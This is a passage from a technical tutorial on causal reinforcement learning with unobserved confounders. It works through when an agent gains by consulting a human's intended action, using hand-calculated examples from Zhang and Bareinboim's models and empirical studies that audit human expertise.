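| North | Give the drug | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| North | Withhold it | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| North | Average over all visits | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| South | Give the drug | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| South | Withhold it | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| South | Average over all visits | 0.75 | 0.55 |

At North, an agent acting alone gives everyone the drug and achieves 0.60. An agent that consults the physician gives it only when the physician would, and achieves (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70, so consulting gains 0.10. At South, the drug is better whatever the physician intends, so both agents give it to everyone and achieve 0.75, and consulting gains nothing. The South physician can still partly tell who benefits more, since the drug adds 0.30 for the patients she would treat and only 0.10 for the others. But she withholds it from patients it would help a little, so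 an agent that deferred to her would achieve only 0.70.

Knowing the human's intention may bring no gain for other reasons, even when the diagram has an arrow from a confounder to the human's action. Suppose that wealthy patients are healthier than poor ones by the same amount with or without the drug. The physician's intention may then predict the score very well, but it doesn't help choose the treatment. The intention may also contain no relevant information at all. In the published simulation, the physician's decision at a given corticosteroid level depends on whether exactly one of two fair coins, mood and wealth, comes up 1. If only mood affected health, the diagram would still have an arrow from mood to her action, but her intention would be useless because she would be equally likely to give the drug to patients in a good mood and patients in a bad one.

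When actions affect later states, the formula uses the long-run value Q(s, x', x), which also depends on the intention, instead of the immediate reward. An intention can then be valuable because it helps predict the next state, even if it doesn't help predict the immediate reward. The job-training centre in Zhang and Bareinboim's 2016 paper may be an example. The government's score depends only on the applicant's salary status and the decision, so the one-step gain is zero. But the attendant's intention helps predict the next status. If an applicant with status 0 receives decision 0, the probability of status 0 next time is 0.30 when the attendant intended that decision and 0.75 when the attendant intended the other.

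With the paper's printed tables, the next status matters too little for this information to be worth using. An agent acting alone can always take the decision with the higher immediate score, which is 0.6 at status 0 and 0.9 at status 1. If the four combinations of health and family circumstances are equally common, being in status 1 is then worth about 0.31 more in the long run than being in status 0. Departing from this rule because of the attendant's intention would lower the immediate score by 0.3 at status 0 or 0.2 at status 1, and would gain at most about 0.15 through a better next status. The best policy therefore ignores the attendant, despite the arrow and the information. Zhang and Bareinboim report that the consulting agent did better in their simulation of this centre, so the simulation probably used different numbers from the printed ones.

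### Comparing records with a trial

Designers of real systems don't have tables like these. They may have records of what happened when the human was in charge, and sometimes a randomised trial. The records give the "seeing" average, E[Y | s, x], and the trial gives the "doing" average, E[Y_x | s]. The two are related by

E[Y_x | s] = P(x | s) E[Y | s, x] + Σ_{x'≠x} P(x' | s) E[Y_x | s, x']

The last sum covers the people who received x in the trial but would not have received it from the human, and the records don't show how x works for them. If the records and the trial cover the same kind of patients and the same treatment but give different results, these people respond differently from the rest, which means there is a hidden confounder. At North, the drug's success rate is 0.80 in the records and 0.60 in a trial.

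Agreement between the success rates in the records and those in a randomized trial proves less than disagreement does, because the human's intended choice can still be informative when the rates match. Suppose that a physician intends to give each of three drugs, A, B and C, equally often, and that the drug she intends to give always has a 0.5 probability of working. When she intends A, the probability is 0.9 for C and 0.1 for B. When she intends B, it is 0.9 for A and 0.1 for C. When she intends C, it is 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A. Each drug has a success rate of 0.5 in the records, and in a trial each has (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 3, which is also 0.5. An analyst comparing these rates would see no sign of confounding, but an agent that asked the physician which drug she intended to give could raise the success rate to 0.9.

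With only two actions, if the records and the trial agree on both actions in a given state, the equation implies that each action's average reward is the same whatever the human intends, so the one-step gain is zero. There may still be hidden confounders whose effects cancel, as in the hospital where only mood affects health.

Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, combine the two sources into a single number for a treatment that doctors either give or withhold. Let V_U be the average outcome under usual care, V_T and V_C the averages when everyone or no one receives the treatment, and p the proportion whom doctors treat. Then

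G = V_U − (p V_T + (1 − p) V_C)

compares the doctors with a lottery that treats the same proportion of patients. It also equals the covariance between receiving the treatment and benefiting from it. A positive G means that doctors tend to treat the patients who benefit more. It doesn't mean that anyone should follow their advice, as Shahn and Stensrud point out. G is 0.70 − 0.575 = 0.125 at North and 0.70 − 0.65 = 0.05 at South. It is positive at both, though at South treating everyone is better than deferring and consulting adds nothing.

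If usual care beats treating nobody but loses to treating everybody, and no doctor does worse than treating nobody, then the share of consultations with a doctor who does at least as well as treating everybody is at most (V_U − V_C) / (V_T − V_C). Here V_U, V_C and V_T are the average outcomes under usual care, treating nobody and treating everybody. In one example, treating everybody improves the average outcome by 0.25 over treating nobody and usual care improves it by 0.05, so the share is at most 20 per cent.

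Shahn and Stensrud set aside the possibility that usual care does worse than both treating everyone and treating no one, which they consider implausible in many, but not all, settings. This happens in both the stockroom and the simulated hospital. On empty-stock days, for example, the manager does worse than an imitator that orders equally often at random, and G is about −0.14. Real experts whose instincts are so consistently wrong are probably rare, so the size of the gains in the published simulations is probably not typical.

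### Looking for private knowledge in ordinary records

Trials are expensive, so several groups have looked in existing records for evidence that experts use information missing from the data. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) test the hypothesis that the expert's decision and the outcome are independent given the recorded features. They pair patients whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible, and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions. They then count how many decisions disagree with the outcomes, and repeat the coin tosses and the count many times. If the experts' real decisions contain fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled versions, the experts can distinguish between patients whose records look the same.

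They applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals with acute bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Physicians decided whether to admit each patient. The recorded features were the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. A patient had an adverse outcome if they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days.

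The physicians did badly by the usual measure of accuracy. They were right 55 per cent of the time, admitting 86 per cent of patients when only about 42 per cent had an adverse outcome. Admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79 per cent of the time, but it would have missed 27 per cent of the patients who had adverse outcomes, whereas the physicians missed about 1 per cent. A threshold of 2 is a fairer comparison because it would have missed only 3 per cent of these patients, and it would still have been right 66 per cent of the time.

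Nevertheless, the test gave strong evidence that the physicians had extra information. With 1,000 pairs of patients, each pair identical on the nine features, the p-value was below 0.001. A swap changes the number of errors only if the two patients differ in both decision and outcome, which was true of just 44 pairs, so the other 956 contributed nothing. In 42 of the 44, the physician had admitted the patient who later had the adverse outcome and sent the other one home. With only 100 pairs, the p-value was 0.061, so a smaller hospital might have wrongly concluded that its physicians had no extra information.

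A small p-value says nothing about how useful the information is. In a follow-up with the same patients, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, measured how much it improves predictions. Grouping patients with identical features would have been hopeless, since 2,893 patients fell into 669 groups, most of them tiny. They instead formed seven larger groups that are "indistinguishable" to a chosen class of models. Within such a group, the covariance between any of these models' predictions and the outcome is at most a small number α. If Ŷ is the expert's prediction and Y the outcome, both between 0 and 1, then using Ŷ within the group reduces the mean squared error, compared with any model in the class, by at least

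4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α

The models here were decision trees with at most three levels. Physicians' decisions still correlated with outcomes within the groups, so the physicians knew something the models didn't. But adding their decisions to the predictions for 724 new patients reduced the mean squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, which was not statistically significant. Although the physicians' knowledge helped little on average, it may help more in some groups than in others, and a policy could ask for the physician's opinion only in those.

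Experts can also be useful without having private information. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, compared three radiologists with eight leading algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But every algorithm reported a collapse in 148 of the X-rays, nearly 30 per cent. In this group, the radiologists correctly cleared between 19 and 48 per cent of the healthy patients, but they also missed between 7 and 27 per cent of the real cases.

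These radiologists saw only the X-ray, which the algorithms also had, so there was no arrow from hidden variables to the human's action. Theorem 7 still holds, because it compares the best possible policies, and the eight algorithms were not the best possible readers of X-rays. Better algorithms could eliminate this kind of human advantage, but not one that comes from information they never receive. The emergency-room test can distinguish the two kinds of advantage among patients with identical recorded features, because any algorithm that uses only those features must treat those patients alike.

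The most relevant measure for decisions is the improvement in the agent's reward. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines such a measure, the "agent-complementary information value", as the increase in the best achievable payoff from adding a new signal to decisions or predictions already available. This measure is closely related to the gain formula when the new signal is the human's decisions and the baseline is an AI system's predictions.

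### Advisers and judges

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) applied the pair-swapping test to actions meant to change the outcome. They studied advisers at Georgia State University in a randomised trial of a programme that used an algorithm to flag struggling students. Of the 1,037 students in the trial, 520 were in the programme. Their five advisers held 5,269 meetings and recorded what they did at each one from a list of 20 interventions, such as correcting a student's schedule or recommending career counselling.

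For five kinds of intervention, the advisers' choices were related to students' grades or persistence even after allowing for the features available to an algorithm (p < 0.05). Schechtman and colleagues estimate from this that advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked to aim about two-thirds of the interventions at the right students. The advisers' notes mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career goals, which fits this explanation. Still, testing 20 interventions at the 5 per cent level would produce about one such result by chance.

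Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. An agent would probably learn little from asking most of these judges, but might learn a lot from the few who beat the algorithm.

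Tests that pool many experts can also mislead. If a few experts know a great deal and the rest add noise, the pooled result can look weak. If experts respond to the same hidden fact in opposite ways, their signals can cancel completely. The agent should then use the expert's identity along with the intention. The basic MDPUC has only one human with one fixed decision rule, so a designer would have to add the identity to the state.

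### What the records leave out

The biggest obstacle is that records contain only the outcome of the action the human took. At both North and South, half of the patients received the drug, and 80 per cent of treated patients and 60 per cent of untreated patients were healthy. Because the records are identical, no test that uses only them can tell the two hospitals apart, even though consulting is worth 0.10 at North and nothing at South. Schechtman and colleagues prove a related result, that observational data alone cannot establish expertise as they define it. Their definition requires that an action helps, that its effect varies between people and that the expert aims it at those who benefit. Passing the pair-swapping test is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of expertise.

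The test can also give a false positive when the action affects the outcome. Suppose a physician tosses a coin to decide who gets an effective drug. Treated patients do better than untreated patients with identical records, so decisions and outcomes are related even though the decisions reflect no knowledge of the patients. In the emergency-room study, Alur and colleagues address this problem by treating admission as a prediction, not as a treatment. This is reasonable, but admission can still affect the measured outcome, because urgent hospital treatment counts as an adverse outcome and only patients in hospital can receive it. This is less of a concern because a separate specialist usually decided whether to give that treatment, and the data included patients who went home and later returned.

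The gap in the data is more obvious for bail, because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released. Even if a judge detains exactly the right people, there is no direct evidence of it. Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods for such partly observed outcomes, which is one reason to give their results more weight than a simple comparison of judges' and algorithms' error rates.

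The recorded features may have gaps of the same kind. A laboratory value is recorded only if someone orders the test, and clinicians order tests when they suspect a problem. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) shows that if the decision to order can depend on the value itself, directly or through the clinician's suspicion, the data do not determine the distribution of values among untested patients. The data therefore also do not determine how much of a test's predictive power comes from its result and how much from the decision to order it. Determining these requires testing everyone or making a further assumption that cannot be checked against the data.

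A less obvious mistake in the opposite direction is to include traces of the physician's own judgement in the agent's state. Medical records contain many such traces, including orders, referrals and extra monitoring, and a model that uses them may already depend on the clinician, even if nobody planned it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) gives two conditions for these traces to help a model. The clinician's assessment must distinguish the cases that the model is meant to separate, and the recorded action must preserve some of that information beyond the model's other inputs. If the state includes these traces, asking the physician may appear to add nothing. The hospital might then remove the physician and lose the traces too. To test fairly whether the agent can work alone, the designer should include in the state only information that would still be available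 without the physician.

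## Computing the best policy that uses the human's intention

If the designer has the numbers that ordinary records lack, either from a full structural causal model or from estimates of the parts that matter, finding the best consulting policy is a planning problem. Standard MDP algorithms can solve it if the state includes the human's intended action.

### Making the intention part of the state

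At each step, the agent sees the state s, hears the intended action x' and chooses an action x. The pair (s, x') becomes the new, enlarged state, and the available actions stay the same. In 2022, Zhang and Bareinboim proved that an MDPUC with a consulting agent is an ordinary MDP with these enlarged states and the following reward and transition terms:

R(s, x', x) = E[Y_x | s, x']

T(s, x', x; s', x'') = P(S'_x = s', X''_x = x'' | s, x')

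Here s' is the next state, and x'' is the action the human will intend in s'. R is the average reward from doing x in cases where the human was about to do x'. T is the probability, in the same cases, that doing x leads to state s' and intention x''. R and T are both "imagining" quantities, since x may differ from x'.

The Bellman equation for the best consulting policy is then

V(s, x') = max_x { R(s, x', x) + γ Σ_{s', x''} T(s, x', x; s', x'') V(s', x'') }

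Zhang and Bareinboim derived the version for a fixed policy in 2016, and Bareinboim and colleagues give a version with the maximum. The maximum is over x alone because the agent chooses the action but not the human's intention.

The hidden variable is drawn independently at each step, so the agent can ignore earlier intentions as well as earlier states.

The fresh draws also simplify the transition term. The next intention depends only on the next state and the next hidden variable, so

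T(s, x', x; s', x'') = P(S'_x = s' | s, x') P(x'' | s')

Let W(s) be the average of V(s, x') over the human's intentions, which is the value of state s just before the agent asks. The Bellman equation becomes

W(s) = Σ_{x'} P(x' | s) max_x { E[Y_x | s, x'] + γ Σ_{s'} P(S'_x = s' | s, x') W(s') }

This equation has one unknown per state, as in the original MDP, so consulting makes the planning problem hardly any bigger. The equation for an agent acting alone differs only in that the maximum is outside the sum over intentions instead of inside it, and this difference accounts for the whole benefit of consulting.

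### The physician example by hand

The simulated physician follows the rule x' = s ⊕ m ⊕ e. The level s is 0 for low and 1 for high, the mood m is 0 for good and 1 for bad, and e is 0 for a wealthy patient and 1 for a poor one. The published reward table gives the probability of a healthy score for each combination:

| Level | Mood | Wealth | Physician intends to | No drug | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
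| Low | good | wealthy | withhold | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Low | good | poor | give | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Low | bad | wealthy | give | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Low | bad | poor | withhold | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| High | good | wealthy | give | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| High | good | poor | withhold | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| High | bad | wealthy | withhold | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| High | bad | poor | give | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The next level depends only on the current level and the treatment. After a low level, the next one is low with probability 0.9 without the drug and 0.7 with it. After a high level, these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.8.

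The agent's reward term can be calculated, for example, for a patient with a low level whom the physician does not intend to treat. Her intention implies that m ⊕ e = 0, so the patient is either wealthy and in a good mood or poor and in a bad mood, with equal probability. If the agent gives the drug anyway, the chance of a healthy score is 0.9 in the first case and 0.8 in the second, for an average of 0.85. If it withholds the drug, as the physician intends, the chances are 0.2 and 0.3, for an average of 0.25.

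The other entries follow the same pattern. At a low level, doing what the physician intends gives 0.25 and doing the opposite gives 0.85, whichever treatment she intends. At a high level, the figures are 0.15 and 0.75. An agent that doesn't know her intention gets the average of the two figures with either treatment, which is 0.55 at a low level and 0.45 at a high level.

The obvious candidate for the best policy is to reverse her every time. She intends to treat half of the patients at each level, so the agent that reverses her also treats half. A low level then leads to another low level with probability (0.9 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.8, and a high level leads to a low one with probability (0.3 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.55. With γ = 0.99, the values of the two levels satisfy

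W(0) = 0.85 + 0.99 (0.8 W(0) + 0.2 W(1))

W(1) = 0.75 + 0.99 (0.55 W(0) + 0.45 W(1))

Subtracting gives W(0) − W(1) = 0.10 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.25), or about 0.133. Putting this into the equation for W(0) gives W(0) = (0.85 − 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.133) / 0.01, or about 82.4.

Departing from reversal on a single visit lowers the immediate reward by 0.6. The only possible gain is a higher probability of a low level at the next visit. The treatment changes that probability by at most 0.5, and a low level is worth 0.133 more than a high one, so the gain is at most about 0.07. Since this is less than the 0.6 lost, reversal is the best consulting policy.

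The same two equations, with different numbers, give the value of every other policy. The papers do not print these values. They are hand calculations from the published tables:

| Policy | Mean reward, low level | Mean reward, high level | Value starting at a low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the physician | 0.25 | 0.15 | 22.4 |
| Treat at random | 0.55 | 0.45 | 52.4 |
| Best policy acting alone | 0.55 | 0.45 | 53.9 |
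| Reverse the physician | 0.85 | 0.75 | 82.4 |
| Best policy with mood and wealth visible | 0.85 | 0.75 | 82.4 |

The best policy acting alone withholds the drug when the level is low and gives it when the level is high. This does not improve the score at the current visit, but it keeps the level low more often, which adds 1.5 to the score over the long run compared with random treatment.

The last two rows are equal because the physician's intention contains everything about mood and wealth that matters for the choice. The agent knows s, so it can recover m ⊕ e from x'. It cannot tell a wealthy patient in a good mood from a poor one in a bad mood, but both need the same treatment. Knowing which of the two it is treating would improve its forecast of the score, from 0.85 to either 0.9 or 0.8, but would not change its decision.

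The values of single decisions, Q(s, x', x), look quite different from the values of policies:

| Level | Physician intends to | Q, no drug | Q, drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | withhold | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| Low | give | 82.4 | 81.8 |
| High | withhold | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| High | give | 82.2 | 81.7 |

Following the physician for one visit loses only about 0.6 in value, while following her forever loses 60. Bareinboim and colleagues seem to confuse these two quantities in their table for the stockroom, which lists 9 for reversing the manager and 1 for copying him. The 1 is the value of copying him every day, but by their own Bellman equation the entry should be the value of copying him once and reversing him afterwards, which is 0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2.

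### Value iteration and the linear program

With two states, we can guess a policy and check it. For larger problems, a computer can apply the Bellman equation repeatedly, which is called value iteration. In the physician example, starting from W = 0, the first round gives 0.85 and 0.75 for the two levels, and the second gives 1.67 and 1.55. It takes about 740 rounds to come within 0.05 of the answer, which is still very little computation.

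Zhang and Bareinboim instead give a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear. Its unknowns are φ(s, x', x), the expected number of times that the agent does x in the enlarged state (s, x'), with later occasions discounted. The program is to maximise

Σ_{s, x', x} R(s, x', x) φ(s, x', x)

with every φ at least zero and, for every enlarged state (s, x'),

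Σ_x φ(s, x', x) = α(s, x') + γ Σ_{r, z', z} T(r, z', z; s, x') φ(r, z', z)

where α(s, x') is the probability of starting in (s, x'), and r, z' and z are the state, intention and action one step earlier. The left-hand side counts visits to (s, x'). The right-hand side counts the ways of getting there, by starting there or by arriving from somewhere else. Once the computer has found the φ's, the policy is

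π(x | s, x') = φ(s, x', x) / Σ_x φ(s, x', x)

In the physician example, the discounted visits add up to 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. If the first level is low, the solution has 36.8 visits for each of the two intentions at a low level and 13.2 for each at a high level. In all four cases, the agent does the opposite of what the physician intends. The total reward is again 0.85 × 73.7 + 0.75 × 26.3 = 82.4.

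The program is useful mainly because a designer can add constraints to it, such as a limit on how often the agent may consult the human. The 2026 text prints the transition term with its origin and destination swapped, so anyone implementing the program from that text will need to switch them back.

### The published simulations

In their 2022 planning experiment, Zhang and Bareinboim gave each planner the full model and added up the rewards:

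| Policy | Cumulative reward |
|---|---|
| Physician | 4,649 |
| Random treatment | 12,147 |
| Acting alone, MDP planner | 12,162 |
| Acting alone, POMDP planner | 12,164 |
| Consulting | 19,650 |

The two earlier versions of the experiment report totals over 250 episodes. If the totals here also cover 250 episodes, the averages per episode are about 18.6 for the physician, 48.6 for random treatment and 78.6 for the consulting agent. The gaps of 30 match the hand calculation exactly, but each average is about 4 lower than the value calculated by hand, probably because the heading of the printed transition table names the wrong level. If the table's entries are probabilities of a high level at the next visit, the hand calculation gives 18.7, 48.7 and 78.7.

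Under either reading of the table, the best policy acting alone should beat random treatment by about 1.4 or 1.5 per episode, or roughly 350 to 380 in total, but in the simulation it did so by only 15. This remaining discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison with the consulting agent, though it means that acting alone is slightly better than the published totals suggest.

Zhang and Bareinboim reported an earlier version of the same experiment in *Human-Assisted Agent for Sequential Decision-Making* (2017). The totals over 250 episodes were 20,211 for the consulting agent and 13,076 for an agent acting alone, or 80.8 and 52.3 per episode. These averages are closer to the values from the table as printed. Zhang and Bareinboim also gave the physician's intention to a POMDP planner, which found the same policy as the MDP planner, as the theory predicts.

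### The job-training centre

At the job-training centre, the attendant's intention helps only to predict the applicant's next salary status. The best policy ignores it under the tables that Zhang and Bareinboim printed in 2016. With γ = 0.99, a hand calculation gives this policy a value of 74.5 starting from status 0, compared with 70.5 for deferring to the attendant and 61.9 for deciding at random. In the published simulation, however, the attendant did worse than random, which is another sign that the simulation used different numbers from the printed tables.

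The example works as intended after a small change to the scores. Suppose the score depends only on the status and equals the average of the printed values, 0.45 at status 0 and 0.80 at status 1. Every policy that ignores the attendant is then worth 61.9. Copying the attendant is the best policy, worth 70.5, because the attendant's intended decision leads to status 1 with probability 0.70 or 0.75, depending on the current status, while the opposite decision does so with probability only 0.25. An analyst who looked only at immediate rewards would find that neither the decision nor the attendant's opinion made any difference, and would miss the gain of 8.6.

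### Capable, incapable and paradoxical decision-makers

The 2016 paper also has five variants in which hidden factors confound both the reward and the next state. They share one transition table and differ in their rewards. The human's rule is the physician's, x' = s ⊕ m ⊕ e. Zhang and Bareinboim report the results as plots from learning algorithms, but the printed tables are enough to calculate the best policies by hand. These are the values starting from state 0, with γ = 0.99:

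| Variant | Deferring | Best acting alone | Best consulting | Best use of the intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incapable agent | 17.3 | 51.1 | 84.0 | reverse it |
| Capable agent | 69.5 | 51.1 | 69.5 | copy it |
| Paradoxical switching | 18.1 | 48.1 | 72.2 | reverse it |
| Sometimes switching | 38.3 | 58.1 | 58.1 | ignore it |
| Non-optimal | 45.8 | 52.1 | 54.2 | reverse it |

A randomised trial could not distinguish the incapable variant from the capable one, because in each, both actions have a mean reward of 0.55 in state 0 and 0.45 in state 1, and the chances of reaching each next state are also the same. An agent acting alone therefore faces the same MDP in both variants and can achieve 51.1. But an agent that hears the human's intention should do the opposite when the human is incapable and follow it when the human is capable. The hospital's agent knows the ordinary reward and transition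 functions perfectly, but it cannot work out from them alone whether to follow the human or do the opposite.

Automation can also make things worse even when the planner is optimal and its "doing" model is perfect. In the capable variant, replacing the human with such a planner lowers the value from 69.5 to 51.1 because the planner lacks the human's information.

In "paradoxical switching", records and a trial favour opposite actions in both states. The mean rewards are:

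| State | Action | Records | Trial | When the human intends 0 | When the human intends 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.425 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

An analyst who mistook the records for trial data would choose action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1, a policy with a value of 42.5. With data from a real trial, the analyst would correct both choices and raise the value to 48.1. Asking the human what they intend to do would raise it to 72.2, so correcting only the bias in the records would miss most of the possible improvement.

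The "sometimes switching" variant is also confounded, but consulting the human doesn't help because one action is better whatever the human intends, as at the South hospital. Zhang and Bareinboim point out that a designer who is unsure whether confounding matters can still plan with the enlarged state.

They describe the "non-optimal" variant as one in which the intention gives no additional information about rewards or states. Their printed tables do not quite match this description. In three of the four enlarged states, the two actions have equal mean rewards, but taking the opposite of the human's intended action makes state 0 more likely at the next step. State 0 is slightly better, so this gains about 2. An agent that could see the hidden factors would achieve 67.5, so in this variant, unlike the physician example, the intention captures only a small part of what the human knows. How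 close consulting the human comes to seeing the hidden factors depends on whether the human's rule separates the cases that need different actions.

### Is this only an extra observation?

Someone trained in reinforcement learning may see all this as an elaborate way of adding a variable to the state. The agent observes the human's intention before acting, and an MDP's state can include anything the agent observes. In 2017, Zhang and Bareinboim considered a form of this objection from an imagined reader, who argues that the enlarged state must obviously be Markov and that the counterfactual analysis is therefore unnecessary.

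The objection is correct about computation. Value iteration runs the same way whether x' is a physician's opinion or a thermometer reading. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a lemma that, in the model with the agent in charge, the ordinary conditional probabilities given s, x' and x equal the counterfactual ones. A hospital that had consulted its physicians for years, and had logged the intention, treatment and result for every combination, could plan from those logs without referring to counterfactuals.

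Few designers start with such logs, though. They usually have records from a time when the human was in charge and acted on their own intentions. A temperature reading can appear in these records with any treatment that physicians gave at that temperature, but an intention to give the drug appears only with the drug. In the physician example, the records therefore contain only four of the eight combinations of level, intention and treatment. The best policy, doing the opposite of what the physician intends, uses only the other four.

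The causal model tells the designer what to do with the four that the records do contain. Since imagining and seeing coincide when the intended and the realised action agree,

R(s, x, x) = E[Y | s, x]

T(s, x, x; s', x'') = P(s', x'' | s, x)

and the right-hand sides come straight from the records, with the next recorded action serving as the next intention. The 2017 paper states this as a corollary and uses it to give a learning agent a head start. The records can therefore supply the 0.25 and 0.15 of the physician example. Using them for the remaining entries too would be a mistake, because every action would then look equally bad whatever the physician intended, and the agent would have no reason to reverse her.

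With two actions, an ordinary trial can supply the missing half even if it didn't record what the physician intended. At a low level, the drug's trial average of 0.55 is taken over patients she would have treated, who average 0.25, and patients she would not have treated. Each group is half of the total, so the average for the second group must be (0.55 − 0.5 × 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.85. With three or more actions, this subtraction gives only a mixture of several unknown entries, so the designer needs an experiment that records intentions.

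The diagram can show, before any data are collected, that using the human's intention would not improve the policy, as with the physician who sees only the laboratory result.

Bareinboim and colleagues argue that the intention differs from an ordinary context because it exists only while nobody intervenes, and an experiment that sets the action overrides it. This is a little too strong, because their own model with the agent in charge keeps the intention as a separate variable that a policy can use. In practice, somebody has to record the intention before the action happens, whereas a corticosteroid level will be in the file either way.

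Unlike a thermometer reading, an intention also comes from a person, who may react to how the agent uses it. The enlarged MDP assumes that the human's rule f_X stays the same once the agent is in charge. If the physician noticed that the agent always did the opposite of what she advised, she might start advising the opposite of what she thought. Reversing her advice would then carry out her original decisions, and the value of the reversal policy would fall from 82.4 to 22.4. The structural model at least represents the assumption about f_X with a separate equation, which a designer can question.

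The enlarged state (s, x') is not always Markov. Zhang and Bareinboim give a counterexample in which the hidden variable is still drawn afresh at each step but also affects the current state. The human's intention still depends only on that state and that variable, but older observations can now improve the agent's forecasts beyond what (s, x') allows.

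## When the hidden factor lasts from one step to the next

The enlarged state of an agent that consults a human also fails to summarise the past when a hidden factor, such as wealth or a chronic illness, persists from one step to the next.

### The counterfactual Markov property

Zhang and Bareinboim give the name "counterfactual Markov property" to the requirement that the current state and intention suffice. An environment has it if, whatever actions the agent has imposed so far,

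P(s_{t+1}, x'_{t+1} | history; do(x_t)) = P(s_{t+1}, x'_{t+1} | s_t, x'_t; do(x_t))

E[Y_t | history; do(x_t)] = E[Y_t | s_t, x'_t; do(x_t)]

where the history contains every state, intention and action up to the present. The experimental Markov property makes the same demand of an agent that never hears the intentions.

An MDPUC has the property. After hearing the intention, the agent's knowledge of the current hidden variable is

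P(u_t | history, s_t, x'_t) ∝ P(u_t) P(x'_t | s_t, u_t)

Nothing from earlier steps appears on the right-hand side, because U_t is independent of all earlier hidden variables and does not affect S_t. Bareinboim and colleagues' general definition violates the second condition by including U_t in the equation for S_t, which would break the property they later use. Their worked example correctly uses the previous step's hidden variable.

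In an MDPUC+, one hidden input, such as a recent illness that raises today's corticosteroid reading, affects both the current state and the human's choice. Last month's level and treatment help the agent judge how much of today's reading comes from the illness, and so interpret what the physician says. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) defines a confounder as memoryless if it is independent of the past given the current state. The illness fails this test even though it is a fresh draw, because once today's reading is known, last month's level and treatment give information about it. The experimental Markov property still holds, so an agent acting alone does no worse if it ignores the past.

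### The published counterexample

Zhang and Bareinboim prove the point with a model in which everything is 0 or 1. Call the two hidden inputs A and B. Each is a fresh draw at every step and equals 0 with probability 0.6. The equations are

X'_t ← A_t ⊕ B_t ⊕ S_t

S_{t+1} ← S_t ⊕ X_t ⊕ A_t ⊕ B_{t+1}

and the first state is S_1 = B_1, which makes the first intention equal to A_1. The probabilities below are hand calculations from these equations.

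Suppose the agent sets x_1 = 0 and then finds that the second state and the second intention are both 0. It wants to predict the third state, S_3 = S_2 ⊕ X_2 ⊕ A_2 ⊕ B_3, so it needs to know A_2. Two explanations fit what it has seen:

- S_1 and A_1 are equal, which has probability 0.52, and A_2 and B_2 are both 0, which has probability 0.36. Together this gives 0.187.
- S_1 and A_1 differ, which has probability 0.48, and A_2 and B_2 are both 1, which has probability 0.16. Together this gives 0.077.

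A_2 is therefore 0 with probability 0.187 / 0.264, or about 0.71. The third state equals S_2 ⊕ X_2 when A_2 = B_3, which happens with probability 0.71 × 0.6 + 0.29 × 0.4, or about 0.54.

An agent that remembers the first round knows which explanation is right. If the first state and intention were equal, A_2 is 0 and the probability is 0.6. If they differed, A_2 is 1 and the probability is 0.4. The current state and intention are the same in both cases, so they do not carry all the relevant information from the past.

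Forgetting is expensive here. Suppose the agent wants the third state to be 0 and chooses x_2 accordingly, after x_1 = 0:

| What the agent uses | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| States and its own actions only | 0.520 |
| Current state and current intention | 0.522 |
| The first state and intention as well | 0.600 |

Nearly all the benefit of consulting the human comes from combining their current intention with their earlier one. An agent acting alone gets 0.52 with or without memory, as the experimental Markov property implies.

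Zhang and Bareinboim's proof gives 0.5 as the probability that the second state equals 0, and the same for the second intention. The correct figure is 0.504 for each. The difference matters because fair bits would make the probability exactly 0.5, but they would also make the third state equally likely to be 0 or 1 given any information, so the counterexample would fail.

Rearranging the equations gives A_t = X'_t ⊕ S_{t−1} ⊕ X_{t−1} ⊕ A_{t−1}. The agent can therefore carry a single bit forward, updating it each time the human states an intention, without storing the whole history. In most environments, the agent cannot work out the hidden value exactly, so it has to carry probabilities forward instead.

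### Updating a belief from the human's choices

These probabilities are the belief of a POMDP. Zhang and Bareinboim show that a consulting agent in any dynamic SCM faces a POMDP whose underlying state is the pair (s, u) and whose observation is the pair (s, x'). Because the agent sees s, only u is uncertain, and their update rule (Theorem 13) simplifies to

b'(u') = α P(x'' | s', u') Σ_u P(s', u' | s, u; do(x)) b(u)

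Reading from the right:

- b(u) is the agent's present belief that the hidden factor has value u. It already takes account of the current intention x'.
- P(s', u' | s, u; do(x)) is the probability that the hidden factor moves from u to u' and the next state is s'. It uses the realised action x, not the intended one.
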